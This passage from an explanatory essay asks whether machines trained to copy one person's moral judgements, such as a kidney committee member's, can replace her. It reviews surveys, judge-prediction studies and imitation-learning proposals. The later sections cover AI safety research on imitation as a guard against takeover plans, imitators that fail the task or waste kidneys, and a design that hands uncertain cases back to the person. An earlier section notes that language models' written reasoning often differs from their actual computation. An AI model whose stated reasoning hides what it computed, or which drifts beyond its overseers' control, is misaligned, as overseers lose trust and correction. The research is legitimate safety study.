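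Some of the member's reasons may not be in the record, such as something a social worker told her in the corridor. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, lists several studies of imitation when a relevant cause is missing from the data. It also lists one on causal confusion in machines that learn a reward from people's preferences, so recovering a score for each patient does not automatically avoid the problem.

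### Do people want a machine that reasons as they do?

Some of the researchers behind the kidney interviews now argue that engineers should aim to copy people's reasoning as well as their choices. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, claim that many people would rather delegate important decisions to a machine that reasons as they would with enough time and information and can accurately explain its reasoning. They say such a machine may be the only kind some people will trust to act for them when the stakes are high, though they do not claim it is always best.

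To test this, they surveyed 150 Americans, leaving out eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI. The first could not explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained its decisions accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained its decisions accurately, and its designers had made it reason like a thoughtful, informed person. When asked to assume that all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-like AI.

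The participants then chose between the three AIs for 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like AI for five of them, including medical allocation, bail decisions and advice on moral dilemmas. Participants cared less about human-like reasoning in other areas, preferring the AI with foreign reasoning for fixing software and flagging credit card fraud, and the one with no explanation for predicting the weather.

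For kidney allocation and self-driving cars, the researchers asked about each quality separately. Most people considered accuracy essential. Just over a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called this very desirable. More than half wanted truthful explanations, a way to adjust the AI's reasoning, and correction of their own systematic errors.

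The survey also asked how much five qualities would increase people's trust in an AI, first when little was at stake and then when a lot was. The table shows how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose between the two.

| Quality of the AI | Rise in rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear, understandable explanation | 0.80 | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Corrects the user's systematic errors or biases | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
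| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Lets the user adjust its strategy in advance | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Decides as the user would | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.62 |

All five qualities mattered more when the stakes were high, but the importance of resembling the user rose least. The intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the results give only partial support to copying one person. In the choice between 16 tasks, the human-like AI resembled "a thoughtful, informed person", who need not be the participant. People could have preferred that AI because they expected to understand it, or because they trusted thoughtful people more than themselves.

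In a ranking exercise, people preferred a machine that reasoned as they would want to over one whose reasoning was foreign to them, even though they could modify only the second and both were equally easy to understand. So similar reasoning seems to have some appeal beyond being easy to follow. But the participants were ranking imagined machines that were guaranteed to be equally accurate, and the hospital would have no such guarantee. Keswani and colleagues also say that people's desire for this kind of reasoning is not enough to justify using AI in such decisions.

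The position paper describes two obstacles to building a model that decides as the person does. Many models give explanations that no one can check against what the model computed, and language models' written reasoning often doesn't match their computation. Simpler models can be easy to inspect but still work differently from the person, as the weighted sum did for the participant who saw no difference between one dependent and two. The researchers suggest combining several kinds of evidence about how a person thinks, such as their own account, the order in which they look at information, and their answers when one feature changes.

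An exact match may not be necessary. The paper cites research in which military medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less risk than they did, within a professional range. Medics who ignored group membership when treating patients were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured their own group. The committee member might tolerate a machine that gave slightly less weight to a patient's dependents than she did, but she would not tolerate one that considered a patient's race, even if it matched her choices more often.

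### Does a right choice need a right reason?

Suppose the machine's choices depend on exactly the same features as the member's. The machine gives a kidney to a mother of two because she has two dependents, in the sense that it would have chosen differently if she had none. It still does not care what happens to the children. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that this is a moral defect even when the choice is right.

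"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons", by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, raises two objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The first is that no one can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, a problem that training on examples partly avoids. The second would apply even to a weapon that chose its targets as well as a human soldier. The paper argues that decisions about who lives and dies should be made for the right reasons, and that to act for a reason an agent must have something like a belief or desire that counts in favour of the act. It holds that machines have no such attitudes and so cannot act for any reason.

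Purves and colleagues imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country fights a just war against an army made up mostly of that group, and he enlists. He obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets, yet most people would be uneasy about sending him, or about sending a sociopath who follows the same rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. Purves and colleagues liken the machine to the sociopath, and point out that just war theory has long required good intentions as well as permissible acts.

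A natural reply is that the person affected by a decision is owed a good decision, not a good motive. If the member gives the kidney to the right patient only to impress the committee's chair, that is to her discredit, but the patient who was passed over has lost nothing he was entitled to. Two of the philosophers who made the original argument later acknowledged that this kind of point is hard to answer. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* notes that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally much different from being killed by a human soldier.

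The racist soldier differs from the machine in important ways, so his case counts less against the reply than it seems to. People may worry about his future decisions, doubting that he would keep to the rules if he met a civilian from the group he hates. They may also object to his hatred, which a machine doesn't have. The sociopath is a closer comparison because he lacks good motives without having bad ones, but he too might start breaking the rules. If we were certain that he never would, it would be much less clear that his targets had any complaint about his motives.

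Patients may still want more than the right result. One person in the kidney interviews found it frightening that an AI might no longer recognise that a person's life has value. Someone about to be refused a kidney could reasonably want the decision to come from a person who understands what the refusal means. The reply suggests that this wish concerns how the hospital treats the patient, which is separate from whether the kidney went to the right person, but it doesn't show that the wish is mistaken.

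Another possible answer is that the reasons behind the machine's decisions come from people. When a committee writes a points formula for allocating kidneys, it chooses each part for a reason, even though the formula itself has no reasons. A machine trained on the member's record is less closely connected to her reasons, because its engineers kept whatever predicted her choices. If she valued years gained and the machine learned to use age, it did not learn her reason. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers a similar idea, that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it, but does not accept it as a reason for preferring soldiers to weapons. It also raises the argument that deploying the weapons could preserve human life.

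Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection, for example if machines made significantly fewer moral mistakes than soldiers. Simpson (2024) argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that the objection is unsound. Even if it is sound, it gives the hospital a reason to prefer the member to the machine when they decide equally well, and that reason could be outweighed if the machine decided much better.

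The machine that chooses by age has a separate problem, which would matter even if motives didn't. It will pick the wrong patient when age is a poor guide to years gained. Replacing its rule with the right one would fix that, but Purves and colleagues would still object, since the corrected machine would have no more concern for the patients than before. With people, the two problems often occur together, because a motive is evidence about what someone will do next. For example, a committee member who chooses fairly to impress the chair may stop doing so when the chair retires.

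The hospital can look for this kind of evidence in the machine without deciding whether it has motives. It could take the new pair from the table and swap only the patients' ages, leaving the years each would gain unchanged. Then it could restore the ages and swap the years gained. If swapping the ages changes only the machine's choice, and swapping the years gained changes only the member's, the machine has learned the wrong rule, however well it scored on her record.

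## Does the machine copy the person's faults along with their judgement?

A machine trained on an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found this in a study of 29 clinical psychologists, using a method much simpler than a neural network. The psychologists had all used test profiles to rate the same 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

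Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a linear model, which multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. The gain was small, but it mostly held for new cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

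His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A clinician who is bored, tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days, and these random swings can only make his ratings less accurate. The model keeps his usual weights and leaves out the swings.

### When the copy beats the person

A formula called the lens model equation shows when this will work. It breaks down r, the correlation between a person's judgements and the truth:

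r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is how well the recorded features could predict the truth if someone gave them the best possible weights.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the same features predicts the person's judgements. It is lower if the person is inconsistent, relies on facts missing from the record, or combines the features in a way that a weighted sum can't represent.
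- G is how closely the predictions of the person's model agree with those of the best model. It is high if the person gives the features roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the person tends to depart from their own model in the right direction.

A model of the person applies the person's weights in the same way every time, so its accuracy is just G × Re.

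Suppose a transplant doctor forecasts how long a kidney will last in each patient, with G = 0.8, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.75 and C = 0.1. The first part of the formula comes to 0.36 and the second to about 0.05, so her forecasts have a correlation of 0.41 with what happens. Her model does better than she does, with a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Now suppose she also talks to the patients and notices who is likely to stop taking their medication, which the record doesn't show. If this raises C to 0.3 and the other terms stay the same, her correlation rises to 0.52 and she does better than the model. The two are equal when C is about 0.23.

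Replacing her with the model therefore removes her inconsistency, but also anything she knew that the data omit. Replacing Goldberg's psychologists would have lost little such knowledge, since their average C was only 0.08. They had the same 11 scores as the models and never met the patients. A more flexible model than a weighted sum might capture some of what a linear model misses, such as thresholds, but it could not recover information missing from the data, such as what she learned in an unrecorded conversation.

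Nine years later, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes questioned what these models take from the expert. He and his colleague Corrigan had compared models of people's judgements with models whose weights they drew at random, fixing only whether each feature should count for or against. They also tried giving every feature the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the right answer in five data sets, the first of which is Goldberg's.

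| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

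The models of people beat the people every time, but models with random weights did about as well overall as the models of people, and models with equal weights did better on all five tasks. So the models of people can't have succeeded by capturing a fine sense of how much each feature matters. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which features to look at and bad at combining them. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the separate features they had noted did.

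Dawes knew of one published study in which people outperformed the models of them. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right about 44.4 firms on average, compared with 43.3 for their models. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat their loan officers. A model can evidently do worse than the person it copies because of how its builders prepare the data.

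*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a review of 259 tasks from 78 papers, supports the general finding. People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answer, and the estimate for their models was 0.64. The models' advantage was smaller when people had more expertise, when they could learn from experience with the task, and when they had to work out the features for themselves instead of being given them. Tasks with expert judges had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts were using things the linear models missed.

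Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models beat people on 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the true gain could be zero. An experienced committee member is closer to these experts than to the students who served as novices in many of the studies.

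### Why this carries over only partly to moral choices

Goldberg had the diagnoses, so he could tell that the models were better. The hospital has no list of right answers about who should get a kidney, so it can't calculate r, Re, G or C. It can calculate only Rs, which measures how well a model predicts the member's decisions but not whether the model or the member is right.

Some parts of her decisions do have right answers. If she forecasts how many years a patient would gain, the hospital can eventually compare her forecasts with what happened. It can then fit a model to those outcomes and doesn't need to copy her. Goldberg recommended modelling the expert only where there is no record of outcomes, because a model fitted to outcomes usually does better. The best set of weights for his patients had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.43 for the most accurate model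 of a psychologist.

The tasks closest to moral choices in these reviews are four in which the standard of accuracy was someone's judgement, such as a physician's rating of how ill a patient was. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the average gain on these tasks at 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, which is too wide to tell whether the models helped.

Differences in weights that hardly matter in Dawes's forecasts matter more when the choice is moral, because the weights are a large part of what the hospital wants to copy. Dawes notes that if two features are unrelated, a score that counts the first once and the second twice has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that does the reverse. That is often close enough for predicting grades. But suppose one committee member gives double weight to years gained and another gives double weight to time on the waiting list. If the two features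 are independent and follow bell curves, the members will choose different patients in about 20% of randomly drawn pairs. They will disagree only when one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer, and they will disagree on about 41% of those pairs.

Even removing inconsistency may not be an improvement. In the retest study by Boerstler and colleagues, people tended to take longer when they departed from their usual choice. Some may have been confused, but others may have been reconsidering. If the member occasionally sets aside her usual preference for the young because something about a case troubles her, a model will treat these exceptions as noise and average them out. Goldberg could use the diagnoses to establish that such departures did more harm than good, but there is nothing comparable to check her decisions against.

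Her steady faults are a more serious problem, because the model can't average them out. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and give it the wrong weight, a model of them will do the same. Suppose the member marks down patients who have missed appointments, which she takes as a sign that they won't look after a new kidney. Patients without a car miss more appointments, and she has never thought about why. A machine trained on her record will also mark down patients for missed appointments, and so it will wrongly pass over poorer patients.

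The machine could even make a small bias worse. Suppose the member's scoring system takes 0.25 points off a patient's score for missed appointments, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. When two patients are otherwise equal, she picks the one who missed appointments about 44% of the time. A machine that always picks the higher-scoring patient will never pick that one, so these patients lose the chance that her inconsistency gave them. Its designers could have it copy her inconsistency too, but most hospitals would probably object to a machine that allocated kidneys partly at random even when one patient scored higher.

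One advantage of the machine is that an engineer can run it on thousands of invented patients who differ only in missed appointments and see the pattern clearly, which no one could do with the member. The hospital still has to decide whether the pattern is a fault.

### Telling a value from a mistake

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose correcting a surgeon's judgements for bias. This would require engineers to separate what he values from the mistakes he makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that engineers could not do this from his behaviour alone, however much of it they observed.

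One model explains a person's behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Applying p to R gives a policy π, a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π, and many different pairs of p and R produce the same π.

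Suppose the member regularly marks down heavy drinkers. Here are three explanations:

- She thinks that people who damaged their own health deserve a kidney less, and she chooses exactly in line with that value.
- She cares only about years gained, but she overestimates how much past drinking shortens a patient's life.
- She wants drinkers to have priority, and she always picks the patient she values less.

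With the details filled in, each explanation can fit every choice she has made or would ever make, so more records would not help. This problem is harder to resolve than that of the machine that chose by age, which one well-chosen pair of patients could expose.

The third explanation is absurd, but engineers can't rule it out by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's main result. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate her choices. Given a program that does so, a few more lines are enough to add that she wants to do exactly what she does and does it perfectly, so that explanation is about as simple as one can be. So is the claim that she wants the opposite of everything she does and always fails. A realistic account, which describes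 her actual values and her actual errors separately, contains more information than her choices alone and is probably longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the engineers no reason to choose the realistic account, and may even count against it.

This is a particular problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on an assumption, called a planner, about how her choices follow from her goals. The engineers cannot tell from her record whether they assumed the right planner.

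One reply is that people distinguish mistakes from aims all the time. If a friend moves a chess piece to a square where his opponent can take it for nothing, we assume he wants to win and made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann can accept this, because they conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions from outside the behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. We assume a chess player wants to win because we know a lot about people and games. Engineers can give a machine similar assumptions, but then its view of her values will depend partly on theirs.

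Another reply is that the hospital can ask her. Like the participants in the kidney interviews, she may be able to say whether her reason for marking down drinkers is moral or medical. The hospital could also run a small experiment, telling her how many years each patient would gain, according to the best available forecast, and seeing whether she still marks down the drinkers. If she stops, she had probably been using drinking to judge the prognosis. If she continues, she is more likely to be judging what they deserve. Her answers are still behaviour, and someone determined to believe the third explanation still could. But the hospital needs only the modest assumption, which few people would reject, that what she chooses and says when well informed is a better guide to her values than what she does when misinformed.

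This reply works best for mistakes about facts. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated facts from values in a public dispute, with some success. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that these would cause much worse injuries. Both sides were arguing about particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

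The Denver dispute was easier to resolve than the hospital's problem because one bullet was better than the existing one on both counts. Better facts will sometimes settle a question for the committee too, for example by showing that a patient's former drinking makes no difference to his prognosis. But they will not settle whether a parent should come before someone who has waited longer.

Another option, suggested by Ho and Griffiths, is to use what psychologists already know about common errors. The engineers could build known biases into the planner and attribute only the rest of the member's behaviour to her values. But researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as a bias. Psychologists often treat omission bias, which leads some people to refuse a vaccine, as an error, but many moral philosophers think that causing harm is morally different from allowing it. If the member is reluctant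 to take a patient off the waiting list but would not have added that patient in the first place, the engineers have no agreed answer on whether to correct for her reluctance.

The hospital can therefore remove faults from the machine, but someone there has to decide what the faults are. Most people would agree about the missed appointments. The committee might split over drinking, and the engineers would then be taking a side whether they left the pattern in or took it out. If they took it out, the hospital would be relying on its own moral judgement as well as hers.

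### Copies of real judges

The kidney studies used members of the public and imaginary patients. Court records are closer to the committee member's record, since a judge may decide hundreds of similar cases over several years, with real consequences. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained models on individual French appeal judges' decisions about where children should live after their parents separate. He chose this area because the law gives judges a lot of freedom. The law lists factors they may consider, such as the child's wishes and any violence between the parents, but doesn't say how much each should count.

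The data covered 18,937 rulings, each about one child. A language model read the judgments and recorded facts such as what each parent had asked for, whether there was a history of abuse, and who lived near the school. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and one general model on the 11,975 rulings by the other judges. The models predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

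Zambrano scored the models with F1, which combines how often a model is right when it predicts an outcome with what share of the cases with that outcome it finds. He averaged F1 over the three outcomes so that a model couldn't do well just by predicting the most common one, since 67% of the children went to live with their mother. The best models of single judges reached 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which had at least 20 times as many examples. He concludes that judges have stable individual patterns that do not transfer to other judges.

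If that is right, a model can learn much about how one judge decides from a few hundred cases. But the top score overstates how well this worked across the judges. In one set of runs, four of the 13 single-judge models scored below the general model, and in another, two did. The two sets differed only in how Zambrano rebalanced the training examples, yet the score for one judge went from 76% to 86% on the same 100 test rulings. The test sets had between 62 and 165 rulings per judge, so a few cases could change how the models ranked. The main comparison also tested each single-judge model on that judge's cases but the general model on other judges' cases, so a single-judge model could score higher because its judge's cases were easier to predict.

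The models may also have had hints about the outcome, much like the blood test that staff ordered once the committee member had chosen. Zambrano limited the models to facts that would normally be available before a decision, but the language model took those facts from judgments written after the decision. A judge who has decided to send a child to live with the mother may say more about the father's failings than a judge who decided the other way.

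A high score can also be a bad sign. Zambrano discusses Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta's study of asylum decisions. Their model had an F1 score of 89.8% on the full set of cases. When they kept only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who granted it rarely or never, the score rose to 93.8%. The judges at the extremes were easier to predict. A judge who refuses every application is the easiest to copy, because the details of the case make no difference, so a model of that judge would score nearly perfectly on the measure in the firm's brochure.

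Research of this kind is legally risky in France. By Zambrano's account, a law in force since March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. He replaced the judges' names with ordinary French words before linking them to outcomes. As he describes it, the law seems to rule out a commercial copy of a named judge. It also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a particular judge treats fathers or mothers unfairly, which someone would need to know before deciding whether the judge was worth copying.

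In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a single language model to predict the votes of all the US Supreme Court justices, using lower court decisions, written arguments and hearing transcripts from 2010 onwards. When tested on the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 74% of individual votes and 82% of case outcomes. The court mostly takes cases in order to overturn the lower court's decision, so always guessing "reverse" would have scored 65% on votes and 73% on outcomes. People in an online prediction contest scored 81% on votes and 76% on outcomes. The model's lead over them on outcomes amounts to about three cases, because the term had fewer than 60.

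For someone who wants to replace a justice, votes matter more than outcomes, and the model predicted votes only nine points better than a fixed guess. The model also used the questions that the justices asked at the hearing, and a machine that replaced a justice would not have that justice's questions. Stiglitz found that hearing data improved the model's predictions a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

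Stiglitz also found that the cases decided in June, which are often the most controversial of the year, were the easiest to predict. The model got 90% of them right. He thinks this is because the justices divide along familiar ideological lines. A copy can therefore be accurate even in hard moral cases. A machine may predict a person's firm commitments well even when other people strongly disagree with them. People may also disagree about whether the machine has learned a principle or a prejudice in such a case.

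A language model that no one has trained on a particular judge will have tendencies of its own. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges decided an appeal in an imaginary war crimes case. Some saw a sympathetic defendant and others an unsympathetic one, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. The judges were influenced by sympathy and paid little attention to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and changing its instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

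GPT-4o is an old model, and later ones may behave differently. But the result suggests that a machine may not simply inherit a person's faults. If a firm built a judge's replacement by giving a language model a description of the judge, the machine might leave out the judge's sympathy and add a strictness the judge never had. Some people would call that an improvement. Others would say that the judges were using mercy where the law allowed it, and that the machine had lost something valuable. The experiment can't show whether the judges or the machine were at fault, only how they differed.

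### One person, an exemplar or many people

If copying a person also means copying her consistent faults, the choice of person matters a great deal. The hospital could copy the retiring member because it knows and trusts her. This would give it a rule that someone holds, and engineers could ask her what she meant by it while she was willing to help. But unlike a human member, who can change her mind when a colleague objects, the machine would keep repeating whatever was in her record.

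The hospital could instead look for an exemplar, perhaps the most respected transplant doctor in the country, as Hindocha and Badea's argument suggests. Goldberg's results show how much could depend on the choice. His most accurate psychologist's judgements had a correlation of 0.39 with the diagnoses, and his least accurate psychologist's had 0.14. He also looked for a way to identify the best psychologists without using the diagnoses, but did not find one. A psychologist's accuracy was unrelated to how well a linear model predicted their judgements. Agreement with the group was slightly more informative. Models of psychologists who were close to the group's average did about as well as the average, while models of those further from it did much better or much worse.

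Something similar probably applies to moral exemplars. A doctor whose decisions closely resemble everyone else's is a fairly safe choice but offers little that the others don't. One whose decisions are unusual may have noticed an injustice that the others accept, or may have a prejudice that they don't share. The hospital could ask the doctor to explain the unusual decisions, but it would have to use its own moral judgement to assess the explanations.

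The third option is to combine many people's judgements, which worked better in Goldberg's study than modelling individuals. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of one psychologist. A model of this average brought no further gain (0.33), because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency.

Averaging several people's decisions removes some of their faults but not others. Suppose five committee members would all settle on the same patient, but each makes a different choice 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. A majority vote will go wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five mark down patients for missed appointments, the vote will too, and hospital staff may trust the result more because five people agreed on it. People who trained together and work in the same hospital are likely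 to share some of their mistakes.

Combining people's judgements also raises a moral problem that it didn't raise in Goldberg's study. When two psychologists disagreed about a patient's diagnosis, at least one was wrong, so averaging their judgements was a sensible way to reduce error. When two committee members disagree about dependents, they may both be reasoning carefully from different values, so there may be no error to reduce. The hospital could train a separate machine on each member and count the machines' votes, to avoid a rule that no member holds. But it would still be settling a moral disagreement by majority, and the machines could not persuade one another as the members sometimes do.

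The right choice also depends on what the machine is for. The firm is offering to fill one seat on a committee whose other members are human. If it trains the machine on the whole committee's past decisions, the machine will usually side with the majority, which would win without it. Suppose the retiring member was the only one who regularly spoke up for patients with no family. A machine trained on everyone would seldom vote as she did, so those patients would lose their one reliable vote. A machine trained on her alone would keep that vote, but it would also keep her habit of marking people down for missed appointments.

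## Will the machine never do what the person would not do?

Some alignment researchers hope that a machine that imitates a person will never do what that person would never choose to do. A fidelity score does not give that assurance. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano describes a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and then does it. He writes that its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so the user can be quite confident that it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world, unless the user would do that in its place.

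A machine that closely copies a person's decisions may still do something she would never do. Suppose the committee member might choose either patient in a hard case but would never let a usable kidney go to waste. A machine that often picks a different patient than she does in hard cases still does only things she might have done. A machine that copies her closely but wastes one kidney in every 500 does something she never would, and a test on 200 held-back cases would miss this about two times in three.

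Christiano concludes that the copycat has a serious flaw, because a machine often can't do what the person does, even if it is better than the person in other ways. He thinks several other objections have answers. It isn't obvious what it would mean for a person to be in a machine's situation, but we can imagine the user operating the machine by remote control. The user may be bad at the task, as most people would be at steering a robot by hand, but then the machine could imitate a person who has help from another AI.

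### The robot that learns to fail

His example is a human training a robot to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the human does. Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would want the robot to stack them slowly. But if engineers train it to be as similar to the human as possible, a robot that fails every time scores higher on several natural measures of similarity than one that stacks the blocks slowly.

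Suppose the robot stacks the blocks slowly with probability q and otherwise fails. It does the same thing as the human only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × (1 − q). This probability is highest when q is zero, where it is 5%.

Another common measure is the KL divergence, which adds up over all possible outcomes x:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

KL(P || Q) measures how far behaviour P departs from behaviour Q, and it is infinite if P includes anything that Q does not. The human never stacks slowly, so KL(robot || human) is infinite for any robot that ever stacks the blocks. For a robot that always fails, the value is log(1 / 0.05), or about 3.0.

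Total variation distance gives a different result. It is the largest difference between the two behaviours' probabilities for any outcome or group of outcomes. The human stacks quickly 95% of the time and the robot never does, so the distance is at least 0.95. It is exactly 0.95 when q is between 0 and 95%, and rises only when q is higher.

| How often the robot stacks the blocks | Chance of matching the human | KL, robot first | KL, human first | Total variation distance |
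|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 3.0 | infinite | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.5% | infinite | infinite | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.25% | infinite | infinite | 0.95 |
| Always | 0% | infinite | infinite | 1 |

Christiano also says that the robot that always fails would be the hardest to tell apart from the human. For a judge who sees a single trial, it only ties for hardest with every other robot that stacks the blocks in at most 95% of trials, because the best possible judge would be right about each of them 97.5% of the time.

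So the case for failure depends on both the measure and what counts as the same outcome. If the engineers record only whether the blocks end up stacked, a robot that stacks them slowly 95% of the time matches the human perfectly. But then the engineers have decided that speed doesn't matter, which they couldn't have learned by watching the human.

The hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose that when a file lacks an important fact, the member telephones the ward. In 95% of these cases someone answers and she makes her choice. In the other 5% nobody answers, and she lets the kidney go to another hospital. A machine that can't telephone could send a written request and wait an hour for the reply, but she has never done that. If its designers had trained it to maximise its chance of matching her, it would give away every one of these kidneys, because she sometimes does give them away.

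Christiano concludes that an imitator isn't guaranteed to avoid actions its user wouldn't take, and that we shouldn't want such a guarantee, since the right action for the robot is one the human never takes. The most obvious fix, he thinks, is to have the machine maximise something. It could work out what the human is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could seek high marks from a rater who judges how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably give a slow tower a better mark than a collapsed one. But with either fix, the machine would again search for whatever scores highest, and avoiding such machines was a large part of the appeal of imitation.

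Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, defended imitation in the online post *Just Imitate Humans?* He proposed recording how a group of people at a computer respond to what they see, training a machine to respond as they would, and running many fast copies of it. Replying to Christiano's essay in the comments, he wrote that the machine should minimise the divergence from the human to the imitator, which more or less means making good predictions by Bayes' rule. He said it could fail as the robot does if it had too few examples or a poor method of prediction, but would otherwise learn as much of the human's behaviour as it could. He thought that wanting it simply to solve the task meant wishing for a different and more capable kind of safe machine.

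Cohen's measure, the human-first column in the table, doesn't lead the robot to stack the blocks, because it is infinite whatever the robot does. If the robot could occasionally stack them quickly, it would do best on this measure by doing so as often as possible and failing in all the other trials. Cohen has a clear account of what an imitator should aim for, but Christiano's point that the result may be useless still stands whenever the machine lacks an ability that the person relies on.

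The order of the two names also determines whether a low divergence guarantees that the machine will never do what the person wouldn't. Suppose that in a close case the member would pick each patient half the time and would never leave the kidney unused, while the machine would pick each patient 49.5% of the time and leave the kidney unused 1% of the time. The divergence is only about 0.01 with the human first, which is nearly perfect, but it is infinite with the machine first because the machine sometimes does something the member never would. Training a machine to predict a person reduces the human-first divergence, so a machine could do very well in training and still waste one kidney in every hundred close cases.

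### A machine that hands the decision back

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to deal with this problem. When it is uncertain what the person would do, it leaves the decision to her. It also learns while it works, with no restarts. Earlier theory on imitation learning assumed that the machine could start again after things went wrong, but a kidney committee can't, and an early mistake can put a machine in situations that the person would never have faced.

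The machine begins with a list of hypotheses about how the person decides, each with a starting weight. Whenever she makes a decision, the machine raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the weights of the others. In a new case, it uses only the hypotheses with the highest weights. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of them gives to her taking that action, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the machine hands the case to her with the remaining probability.

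Suppose there are three leading hypotheses about what the committee member would do with a kidney.

| Hypothesis | Patient A | Patient B | Leave unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

The machine picks patient A with probability 0.4, picks patient B with probability 0.1, and asks her with probability 0.5. It never leaves the kidney unused, because at least one leading hypothesis rules that out. A machine that averaged the three hypotheses would leave it unused about 0.7% of the time. If one of the leading hypotheses correctly describes how she decides, the machine can't do anything on its own that she would never do.

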